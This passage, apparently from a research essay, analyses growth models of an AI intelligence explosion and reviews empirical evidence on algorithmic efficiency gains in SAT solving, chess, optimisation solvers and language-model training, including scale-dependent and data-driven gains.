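The models also depend on what *A* stands for. The size of an AI workforce depends on inference efficiency, but according to Chan and colleagues, existing estimates of *r* for AI research use training efficiency, and nobody knows whether the two have similar returns. A complete measure would combine both with capability gains that neither captures.

The usual growth model treats greater AI capability as a larger number of researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, under this model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on the first GPT models. The paper finds this implausible and models capability and efficiency separately. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, while efficiency is how much research it gets from each unit of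 compute on those tasks.

A superintelligence can by definition do nearly all the tasks, so its capability in this narrow sense can't rise much. Efficiency gains would then matter more, and the simple model would fit better than it does for present AI. But the objection about the students still applies to the superintelligence's more capable successors, so the simple model may underestimate the self-improvement loop.

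The choice of measure can also create an apparent explosion. Suppose *A* is the average time an AI system works before it makes a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable on a certain set of tasks, *A* becomes infinite, even though the percentage of tasks it gets right may have risen only from 99 to 100. Ord compares this to the early mathematics of black holes, in which an infinity at the edge came from the coordinates physicists were using. He makes the same criticism of METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of how long a task AI can complete. It could become infinite while the system still lacked creativity or learned slowly from new experience.

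### More than one feedback loop

In the basic model, efficiency affects further progress in only two ways, by enlarging the workforce and by making new ideas harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition that allows for other influences. It uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent rise in another. If the change is a 0.5 percent rise, the elasticity is 0.5.

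Suppose a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems 0.8 percent more capable, and a 1 percent gain in capability makes algorithms improve 0.9 percent faster. Multiplying the two gives this loop a strength of 0.72. Efficiency also affects further progress directly, because past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder. If a 1 percent gain in efficiency directly makes algorithms improve 0.1 percent faster, the total is 0.82.

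Cunningham and colleagues show that growth accelerates when this total elasticity is above 1, stays exponential when it equals 1 and fades when it is below 1. In the basic model, the direct effect is 1−β and the loop through AI labour has strength λ. Their sum is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so the earlier condition is a special case of this one.

An advantage of this approach is that it requires knowing only how strongly each step responds at present, not the full equation for how people, AI systems and chips combine to produce research. But these responses can change, so a loop may pass the test for a few months and then fail it.

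Cunningham and colleagues call such a period a growth spurt and describe two ways it might end. A spurt can end because AI can improve only some parts of the work. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, the total compute needed can fall by at most half. A spurt can also end because one part is close to its limit. If the low-level code that runs calculations on the chips already achieves 50 percent of what the hardware can do, it can improve by a factor of two at most.

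Uneven progress is a serious concern with present AI, which probably helps most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making a model run faster. A superintelligence could work on every part of algorithm design, but each part would still have its own limits, and the slow ones might determine the overall pace.

Cunningham and colleagues also separate the abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broader abilities that make AI useful in the economy. The loop needs only the narrower abilities, so a system could keep getting better at designing algorithms without a matching acceleration in, say, medicine or manufacturing. But broader abilities could also help the loop, since they can earn money to buy chips and data.

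*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes such outside loops in a model where progress in one field of research helps others. In this model, loops that would fade on their own can accelerate together. Suppose a 1 percent gain in software speeds up further software progress by 0.8 percent, and the same is true of hardware. Each loop would fade on its own because 0.8 is less than 1. But if a 1 percent gain in either also speeds up the other by 0.3 percent, the combined strength is 1.1 and both accelerate.

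In one of Davidson and colleagues' simulations, software research is fully automatic, AI does 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes mathematically infinite within six years. That result depends on hardware and the rest of the economy also improving, so it doesn't apply to a system with a fixed stock of chips. But it suggests that a somewhat weak software feedback loop could start to accelerate once its owner gained a growing supply of hardware, though over years instead of months.

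In the model from *Recursive Criticality*, AI research as a whole can accelerate when organisations share their improvements, even if none of them could accelerate alone. A system with little hardware might therefore benefit a great deal from discoveries others made on larger machines, even without getting more chips.

### Limits on parallel research

In all the models above, enough researchers could achieve any rate of progress. If λ is below 1, doubling the pace takes more than twice as many researchers, but some number is always enough. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, and some of that work has to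 happen in order.

AI research has the same problem. Some calculations in a training run can't start until earlier ones have finished, so additional chips allow more runs at once but can shorten a single run only so far. The researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid duplicating it and learn from each other's results. Trammell uses "parallelization technology" to mean the tools and methods that allow more researchers to work together usefully, such as a system for coordinating teams of AI agents.

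In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them in parallel. He describes three possible outcomes for a loop that would accelerate in the ordinary model:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the ordinary result stands.
- If it improves more slowly than that but still faster than the technology as a whole, growth accelerates, but less quickly.
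- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

So in Trammell's model, an r above 1 is necessary for acceleration but may not be enough, and an r below 1 still implies that the loop fades.

AI systems that do research should be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the existing ones know, without years of education, and they can share code and results. Trammell expects this to greatly increase how many researchers can work together, but he points out that there could still be a limit. Like Salvaggio, he sees the similarity among present AI systems as a limitation, but he expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

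Limited hardware makes Trammell's objection less pressing at first. A superintelligence that can run only a few copies of itself has few researchers to coordinate, and it would reach the limit only after large gains in efficiency. It could also use those gains to make each copy smarter instead of running more copies.

Nobody has measured how quickly parallelization technology improves. Trammell proposes giving the same research problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, to larger and larger groups of AI agents for the same length of time, and seeing at what group size extra agents stop helping. Researchers could then test whether better coordination tools change that size.

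### How far the equations can be trusted

The models supply the exact condition that Good's argument left out, but they are much less reliable as forecasts. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested these equations against growth of a few percent a year, whereas growth in an intelligence explosion would be many times faster. The estimates of λ and β also come from human researchers, at levels of efficiency that a superintelligence would already have surpassed, so both numbers could be quite different in its case.

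Measurements of the loop over a limited period can't establish how it will grow later unless the form of the equation is already known. Ord imagines a system whose capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If this pattern continued, capability would never reach infinity, even though the early growth looks like the start of a run towards it. Later growth is hardest to predict when r is close to 1, because a small measurement error then changes the predicted outcome.

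The Jones equation also sets no upper limit on algorithmic efficiency, although real hardware must have one. As efficiency approaches that limit, r has to fall below 1 and eventually to zero. How high the limit is can matter more than the starting value of r. If the best possible algorithms were only ten times as efficient as the first superintelligence's, the accelerating loop in the table would reach the limit in about eleven months, assuming it did not slow down on the way, and its growth rate would by then have risen less than 2.5-fold.

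## Algorithmic gains in computing outside machine learning

The growth models do not establish how quickly algorithms get harder to improve or how much they can still be improved. Researchers have been improving algorithms for sorting, scheduling, chess and many other tasks since the 1940s, and several studies have tried to separate those gains from the ones due to faster computers.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) studied how quickly software had improved in order to inform debate about an intelligence explosion. She reasoned that once intelligence depends on software, it may improve as quickly as software does. She collected competition results, ratings and published tests, rather than running programs herself, in six areas: satisfiability (a kind of logic puzzle), board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning.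 She concluded that algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as hardware had.

The evidence behind that range is uneven. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale over four decades, and about half of that gain seems to come from hardware, but the estimates are very noisy. In factoring, the record rose from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222, but the computing time used to set a record also grew about ten-thousandfold after 1990, and Grace couldn't tell how much of the progress came from better methods. Her physics figures come from a report arguing for more funding of such simulations, and its examples were probably chosen to be flattering. She advises treating many of the estimates as optimistic.

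### Old and new programs on one computer

A cleaner way to measure algorithmic progress is to run old and new programs on the same computer, but the result depends on which computer is used. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Christiano distinguishes absolute improvement, which would have helped on the old machines too, from adaptation to bigger machines. Comparing the programs on an old computer measures only absolute improvement, while comparing them on a new one measures both. A superintelligence that can't get more chips would have to rely on absolute improvement.

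In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold and colleagues studied two kinds of planning problem. Linear programming finds the best plan when all costs and limits are simple proportions, as in choosing the cheapest mix of ingredients. Mixed-integer programming also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft on a route, which makes the problem much harder. The researchers had to use a new computer because current programs no longer run on the old ones.

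For each problem, Koch and colleagues compared the fastest result from a group of solvers from around 2001 with the fastest from a group available in 2020, running them all on one modern PC. The new solvers were about 9 times as fast on linear problems and 50 times as fast on mixed-integer ones. They also ran unchanged code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the modern PC, which was about 20 times as fast. Algorithms therefore gained less than hardware on linear problems and more on mixed-integer ones.

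The fiftyfold figure leaves out the most impressive gains, because it covers only problems that the old solvers could finish within a day. In a standard set of 240 mixed-integer problems, the old solvers failed on 149, even on the modern PC. The new ones solved those 149 in an average of 104 seconds. Koch and colleagues decline to combine the two results, because the combined "speed-up" could be anything from 37 to over 8,000, depending on the time limit and the penalty for failure. But the fiftyfold figure probably includes some adaptation to hardware, because the new solvers could use eight processor cores, while most of the old ones could use only one. Developers had also tuned the new solvers on some of the test problems.

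Earlier studies of a single commercial solver, CPLEX, suggest that progress was once much faster. Koch and colleagues cite one that found a thousandfold speed-up from algorithms on linear problems between 1987 and 2001, compared with the ninefold gain of the next two decades. On mixed-integer problems, CPLEX became about 12 times as fast between 1997 and 2002, or 64 percent faster a year, but only 4.7 times as fast over the following ten years, or 17 percent a year. The studies used different test problems, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but they fit slowing progress much better than accelerating progress.

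Koch and colleagues report that each new idea now helps with a smaller share of problems, though every solver release still brings significant gains. In 2020 no leading solver used graphics processors, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes part of the continuing progress on linear problems to these processors.

### New programs on old computers

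In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested new programs on an old computer and old programs on a new one. The programs were SAT (satisfiability) solvers, which determine whether some choice of "true" and "false" for each variable makes a logical formula true. Three solvers dating from 2016 to 2019 ran on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III, and three dating from 1996 to 2003 ran on a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved for these two combinations and for the two reference points, old solvers on the old computer and new solvers on the new one.

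| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

Twenty years of better algorithms therefore helped slightly more than twenty years of better hardware. If a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers solves it, the two tie at 124 problems each.

The new solvers also gained much more from the modern computer than the old ones did. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved 195 problems on the modern machine, the most of any solver, but only 77 on the 1999 machine, the fewest of the three new solvers. Fichte and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suspect its developers tuned it closely to modern hardware. They also left out many recent problems that are too large for the old computer, and they warn that other problem sets might give different results.

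*Measuring hardware overhang* used a simulation to show that Stockfish could match Deep Blue on an ordinary 1994 computer. The simulation consisted of about 10,000 games on modern hardware, with a limit on how many positions the program could examine to imitate slower machines. Stockfish 8, from 2016, has a rating of about 3,400 on a modern PC. Its rating fell to Kasparov's level, 2,850, at 68 million instructions a second, slightly below the roughly 70 million that a 486 processor from 1994 can run.

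The gap between old and new programs equalled at most a little over ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. This is a direct measurement of a hardware overhang. The simulation may overstate the gap somewhat, because the program had modern amounts of memory.

The gap shrinks on even slower machines, where no program can do much. The author guesses that future algorithms will never gain more than a factor of 1,000 on a computer like the 486. Newer methods don't always help on old hardware. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a simulated 1990s machine.

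### Gains grow with the size of the problem

These studies all cover a few well-known problems, which researchers may have chosen because progress on them was fast. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) tried to avoid this selection bias by taking every important problem they could find in 57 textbooks, 113 problems in all, and tracing the algorithms for each through more than 1,100 research papers. They used published formulas to calculate how many steps each algorithm needs in the worst case, without running any of them, and compared the gains since 1940 with the growth in processor speed.

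Such formulas describe how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, *n*. In the maximum subarray problem, for example, the task is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The obvious method, from 1977, takes about *n*³ steps. By 1982 researchers had found one that takes about *n*. The gain is *n*², which is 10,000-fold for a list of a hundred numbers and a trillionfold for a list of a million. The Computing Community Consortium (2024) compares that trillion with a 30,000-fold gain from hardware over 30 years. The trillion exaggerates the practical benefit, however, because nobody would have used the original method on a list of a million numbers. At a billion steps a second, it would need more than 30 years.

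Sherry and Thompson found the same dependence on size across the whole collection.

| Size of input | Median gain from algorithms per year | Problems where algorithms improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 18% |
| One million | 15% | 30% |
| One billion | 28% | 43% |

Rates of improvement varied enormously around the medians. For just under half of the problems, algorithms improved little or not at all at any problem size, while for 14 percent they improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average. In the latter group, the first algorithm typically took exponentially many steps, which made it useless for all but tiny inputs, and a later one reduced the steps to a manageable number.

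Grace found a milder version of the pattern in actual running times. In SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011, on roughly similar hardware, solving times fell by 24 percent a year for problems that had at first taken over 100 seconds and by 9 percent a year for those that had taken less than a second.

This is a disadvantage for a superintelligence with little hardware, which would have to use smaller models and less data. It may be a modest disadvantage, since even a small language model involves billions of numbers, which is large by the table's standards. Sherry and Thompson suggest that this large scale is why algorithms have mattered especially in machine learning. But they studied only exact algorithms, which guarantee the right answer, and neural network training does not guarantee it.

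### Jumps and averages

Progress on a single problem usually comes in jumps. Problems in Sherry and Thompson's collection had an average of only 1.44 improvements after the first algorithm, while hardware improved a little every year. One SAT problem in Grace's report took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a gain of about 16,000-fold. Over the next five years, the speed improved only another 11-fold. The source doesn't specify the hardware, but faster hardware alone can't explain the gain from 1994 to 1996, because no computer became thousands of times faster in two years.

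Progress looks much smoother when averaged over many problems. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) attributes the steady gains in optimisation solvers partly to the mixing of many problems of varying difficulty. Chess program ratings, which also combine many small improvements, rose fairly steadily for decades. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump as large as ten years of ordinary progress. The largest, in 2008, equalled four years, and part of it came from a change in the test hardware.

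An AI system also relies on many algorithms, from low-level code for multiplying numbers to the training method. Its overall efficiency could rise gradually even if each algorithm improved in jumps. A large overall jump would be more likely if one algorithm were holding back the rest.

Averages can also look smooth even when progress on each problem is slowing. Grace points out that if algorithms improve most on hard problems, progress on any one problem should slow as it becomes easier. Koch and colleagues describe this pattern. A new algorithm first makes an unsolvable problem solvable, then better algorithms and hardware both make solving it faster, and once the problem is easy, nearly all further gains come from hardware. The field keeps advancing because people move on to harder problems. A system trying to become more efficient at one fixed task can't move on in this way, but a superintelligence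 whose successors take on harder research could.

### Why some problems stop improving

The exponent for the maximum subarray problem has not improved since 1982, and it cannot improve. Any correct algorithm has to read all *n* numbers in the list, so none can take fewer than *n* steps, a proven limit called a lower bound.

Sorting has a less obvious limit. A million items can be in any of 1,000,000! orders (a million times 999,999 times 999,998 and so on). Comparing two items gives a yes-or-no answer, which at best halves the number of orders still possible. Getting down to one order takes about 18.5 million halvings, so no method based on comparisons can always succeed with fewer. Merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, never needs more than about 19 million comparisons. A superintelligence could reduce that maximum by less than 3 percent.

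A lower bound applies only to the problem as stated. If the items to be sorted are whole numbers from a limited range, a program can count how often each one occurs, without comparing any of them, and finish in a number of steps proportional to the number of items. A program that may return a nearly correct answer can sometimes avoid a bound as well. We can therefore infer little from lower bounds for exact problems about how efficient AI could become, since developers want good performance and don't need any particular calculation.

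In other cases, researchers only assumed a limit existed. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network. For decades the best algorithms took roughly *n*² steps for 3SUM and *n*³ for all-pairs shortest paths, and many computer scientists believed that nobody could lower the exponents. They used this belief to argue that many other problems were hard.

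In October 2026, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams on the write-up, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers then simplified and strengthened it. An AI system had found better algorithms for problems on which people had been stuck for decades, so a long halt in human progress is weak evidence that no faster algorithm exists.

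In practice, though, the new exponents save almost no work. For a list of a billion numbers, going from *n*² to *n*^1.9992 removes less than 2 percent of the steps. Halving the steps would require a list of about 10^376 numbers, while the observable universe has only around 10^80 atoms. For a network of a million points, the saving is 0.7 percent. Even these savings would disappear if the new algorithms needed slightly more work per step.

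Extra work of this kind has kept some famous algorithms out of use. Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation of the Coppersmith–Winograd method for multiplying large tables of numbers, or of its successors, although these methods have the best exponents. Such cases seem to be exceptions, since for the 65 percent of problems where they could count the actual steps, the gains were nearly the same as the exponents implied.

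### Progress while computers were growing

Researchers had faster computers every year while making all these gains, and the gains may have depended on that hardware. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, Hanson asks why hardware and algorithms have improved by such similar amounts. He favors the explanation that decent ideas for better algorithms are always plentiful, but researchers can't explore most of them until computers are fast enough. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) likewise concludes that progress in five areas, including chess, has relied on exponential growth in computing power.

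If Hanson is right, algorithmic progress would slow on fixed hardware. Chess shows how this could happen. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes by having versions of the program play thousands of games against each other. The finished program can play at Kasparov's level on a 1994 computer, but people could hardly have developed it on one. A hardware overhang can therefore be hard to exploit using only the existing hardware.

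A superintelligence might need fewer tests, because it could predict more of the results. Some algorithms need hardly any testing, because a proof is enough to show that they take fewer steps than older ones, as with the fast maximum subarray method and the new 3SUM algorithm. It is unclear how much of AI research could rely on proofs in this way, since researchers usually can't prove in advance that a change to a neural network will help.

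The other large difference is that none of these programs did the research. A faster SAT solver doesn't design the next SAT solver, so the record covers only the half of the loop in which research produces better algorithms. It also rarely includes the amount of research effort. Grace found that even for a chess program with one known author, it was hard to tell how much time the author had spent or how many ideas came from other people. Without such figures nobody can calculate r, and the slowdown in linear programming could mean that ideas became harder to find or that fewer people were looking for them.

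## Algorithmic efficiency gains in machine learning

The first superintelligence will probably run on some descendant of today's neural networks, so the record of machine learning matters more here than that of SAT solvers or chess programs. The measure is again compute, in this case the amount needed to train a network to a fixed level of performance. Researchers usually count it in arithmetic operations, so faster chips don't affect the result.

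In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown tracked the compute needed to train a network to the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. By 2019, it had fallen by a factor of 44, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Newer networks needed fewer passes through the training images and fewer operations per image. But the measured gain also depends on how much compute the starting point wasted. If AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 passes, the gain would have been 30-fold.

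In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the trend in image recognition from published results, without training any networks. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that their study found a faster pace, with the compute needed for a given accuracy halving every nine months.

### Language models

Ho and colleagues then applied the statistical method to language models, which learn by predicting the next word or word fragment in a text. Performance here means loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts, so a lower loss is better. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted the equation

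*loss = a/N^α + b/D^β*

where *N* is the effective size of the model, *D* is the effective amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. Better algorithms enter the equation as if they made *N* and *D* larger by a fixed percentage every year.

Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They found no strong evidence that this pace changed over the period they studied. Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold efficiency gain, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. They advise caution about the 22,000-fold figure because their data don't show a gain of even 10,000-fold.

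The equation also relies on the doubtful assumptions that algorithms improve as a function of time, that they improve by the same factor for small and large models, and that all developers are equally good at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the last assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

### Recent estimates

The 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues use in their worked example comes from newer work by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of about 6 each year, though the factor ranges from 2 to 50 for different families of models. Other methods gave central estimates of 10 and 20.

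These ranges appear in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, who was also a lead author of the 2024 study. Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year when training after the initial phase is included, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The error bars in the studies he reviews range from 1.1 to 300.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a still higher estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It fits a line through the models that used the least training compute of any so far to reach a given capability. The estimate is for catching up to existing models, which a developer can do by training on those models' answers. A superintelligence trying to build something better than itself would have no better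 model to copy. Some studies that tried to exclude such copies still found very fast progress, so copying may not explain all of it.

A simpler measure is the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, and they attribute the whole drop to algorithms. But they don't specify the hardware, and faster chips also shorten training time, so the figure may overstate the gains from algorithms.

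| Fixed level of performance | Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 16 months |
| A given language-model loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 8.4 months |
| GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| A given ECI score | 6× | 4.5 months |

The table is not proof of acceleration, because its rows cover different tasks and methods. The ECI row also includes some gains from later stages of training that the rows above it mostly leave out.

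These figures are all for training. The best evidence on inference efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers the chips can run, comes from prices. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cottier and colleagues, which found that the price of running a model at a given level of capability fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware, which would not help a system with a fixed stock of chips, and competition between sellers may also have lowered prices. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes another study that tried to remove both effects by looking only at openly available models and adjusting for the fall in hardware prices. The remaining gain was about threefold a year, a doubling every seven or eight months.

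### How little the known improvements explain

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's algorithms should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet Ho's essay points out that the two designs do not look very different.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the missing gains by experiment. They started with ablations, which measure how much worse a working system gets when one component is swapped out. They trained a small transformer, replaced its modern parts with older ones, and compared the compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

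The parts included the rule for adjusting the network during training, the schedule for the size of those adjustments, the method of tracking word order, and normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range. The schedules made almost no difference. Normalization and the adjustment rule helped most, but each by less than a factor of two.

Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading kind of language model before the transformer. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory, whereas a transformer can compare all the words in a passage at once. Switching fully from the LSTM to the modern transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the gains from the separate improvements would have given 21.7, so their effects partly overlapped.

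Three other improvements were hard to test at this scale, so the researchers took estimates from other studies:

- a factor of 2 for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each word
- a factor of 3 for better training data
- a factor of 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into pieces

Multiplied by 7.9, these give a total of about 76. This is almost 300 times smaller than the 22,000 from the statistical study.

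### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues propose to explain this by saying that the largest gains were scale-dependent. As a made-up example, suppose an old method's error falls as the fourth root of compute, and a new method's error falls as the cube root. The two methods are equally good with one unit of compute.

| Error to reach | Compute with the new method | Compute with the old method | Gain |
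|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 8 | 16 | 2× |
| 1/10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10× |
| 1/100 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 100× |

The new method would give a twofold efficiency gain on a small machine and a hundredfold gain on a large one. The gain grows only because the developer uses more compute, not because the algorithm has improved further.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for this pattern in real systems by training LSTMs and transformers ranging from 1.6 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training) to between 20 and 30 million. For each design, they fitted a curve to the lowest loss reached at each amount of compute, after subtracting the loss that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. The remaining loss fell as *C*^−0.067 for LSTMs and *C*^−0.093 for modern transformers, where *C* is compute.

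The small difference between the exponents matters more as compute grows. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute. Extending the curves to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives a factor of 77. Hernandez and Brown had found a similar gain in machine translation, where a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute.

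Most other improvements save roughly the same proportion of compute at every scale the researchers tested. A transformer with four parts reverted to early versions had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's. Changing the adjustment rule also left the exponent about the same.

Researchers found one other gain that depends on scale, which came from changing how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Under an influential 2020 rule, named after its lead author Kaplan, most of any extra compute goes into a larger model. Under a 2022 rule, known as Chinchilla, model size and training text grow in equal proportion. The mistake in the older rule wasted little compute at the model sizes Kaplan's team had tested, but it wasted more as models grew.

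Gundlach and colleagues then extended all their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Source of the gain since the LSTM | Factor at the 2023 budget | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

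The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The gap could come from better data, improvements nobody counted, or errors in either estimate.

The extrapolation is the weakest part of this work. Its largest LSTM runs used under 10^17 operations, so the curves have to hold for another five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the measurements at 10^16 operations, the total would be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000. The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very few have done the same for LSTMs. Developers did not all follow Kaplan's rule, so the gain from replacing it is partly hypothetical. The direct measurements at small scale are much more reliable. They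 show that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, though nobody knows exactly how large it becomes.

### What this means on limited hardware

According to Gundlach and colleagues, a decade of better algorithms might have made training runs limited to 10^16 operations as little as 20 times more efficient. That would be slower than the improvement in chips under Moore's Law, which is about 32-fold over ten years. With the measured exponents, each tenfold cut in compute divides the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4, so a system with a hundredth of the compute gets about a sixth of that advantage.

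But a superintelligence on "limited" hardware would be much larger than that. A leading AI chip from 2023 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, so it can do 10^16 in well under a minute. At 40 percent of its top speed, one such chip can do 1.3 × 10^22 operations in a year, the entire budget in the table above. Anyone with a few thousand chips can already use most of the known scale-dependent gains.

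More seriously, these gains would stop growing for such a system. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern transformers that all use the same algorithms but are trained on more compute each year. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. On a fixed stock of chips, that 63 percent annual growth would disappear, and further gains would come only from new improvements the system invented.

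The past trend in algorithmic efficiency probably overstates how fast algorithms would improve on fixed hardware with the same research effort. Estimates of the returns to research effort that rely on this trend have the same problem.

Because the gains depend on scale, better algorithms and more hardware also make each other more valuable. In the example with invented numbers, a hundred times more compute cuts the old method's error by a factor of 3.2 and the new method's by a factor of 4.6. A superintelligence would therefore gain more from extra chips as its algorithms improved. This is the strongest evidence so far that a system that improved its algorithms could also make good use of more hardware, though the improvement alone would not provide that hardware.

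Scale-dependence could also help the self-improvement loop. If a superintelligence with a large stock of chips found a design that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, it could gain a factor of hundreds in efficiency at once, without adding any chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) therefore concludes that scale-dependence could make a software intelligence explosion either more or less plausible, depending on what else one assumes.

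Progress of this kind would be uneven. In the 2023 breakdown, a single change of architecture accounts for 72 percent of a decade's gains, with long periods of small improvements before and after it. Ho suspects that another such design would be hard to find, since otherwise people would have found it already. That is a reasonable expectation for human researchers, but much less reasonable for a superintelligence. Testing would still be difficult, because a design whose advantage appears only at large scale can look unremarkable, or even worse than the existing one, in a small experiment.

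### Is most of the progress better data?

The researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the gains credited so far to algorithms came from better data. Developers trained early language models on barely filtered web pages. They now clean and select the text carefully, and they write or generate a lot of it for the particular tasks they want a model to do well. Ho and colleagues could not test Millidge's idea because their equation does not separate the effects of better text from those of better use of the same text.

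In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published recipe for building a language model and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10^19 operations, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

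Multiplied together, these separate gains come to 44-fold. But when Patel and Han changed the text and the recipe at the same time, they measured a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Here too, multiplying separate improvements overstates the total.

If Millidge is right, a shortage of training compute might matter less, because writing better training material doesn't obviously require a larger training run. Patel and Han report a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in data look like ones automated researchers could find by training on different text and comparing the results. A superintelligence could also write much more training material than people do, and write it more carefully.

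There is reason to be careful with this argument. Filtering out bad text helps small models a lot because they have little room to spare, but Patel and Han suspect that large models can absorb nearly anything useful and gain less from filtering. If so, data improvements would depend on scale in the other direction, helping most on small hardware, and the 12-fold figure would be a poor guide to the largest models.

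The other reason is that filtering draws on a finite stock of data. Most of the collections Patel and Han compared are subsets of the same web archive, and nobody can keep finding better subsets forever. Further gains would have to come from new material, such as AI-written text or tasks whose answers a computer can check. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines several possible data shortages and concludes that they would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating.

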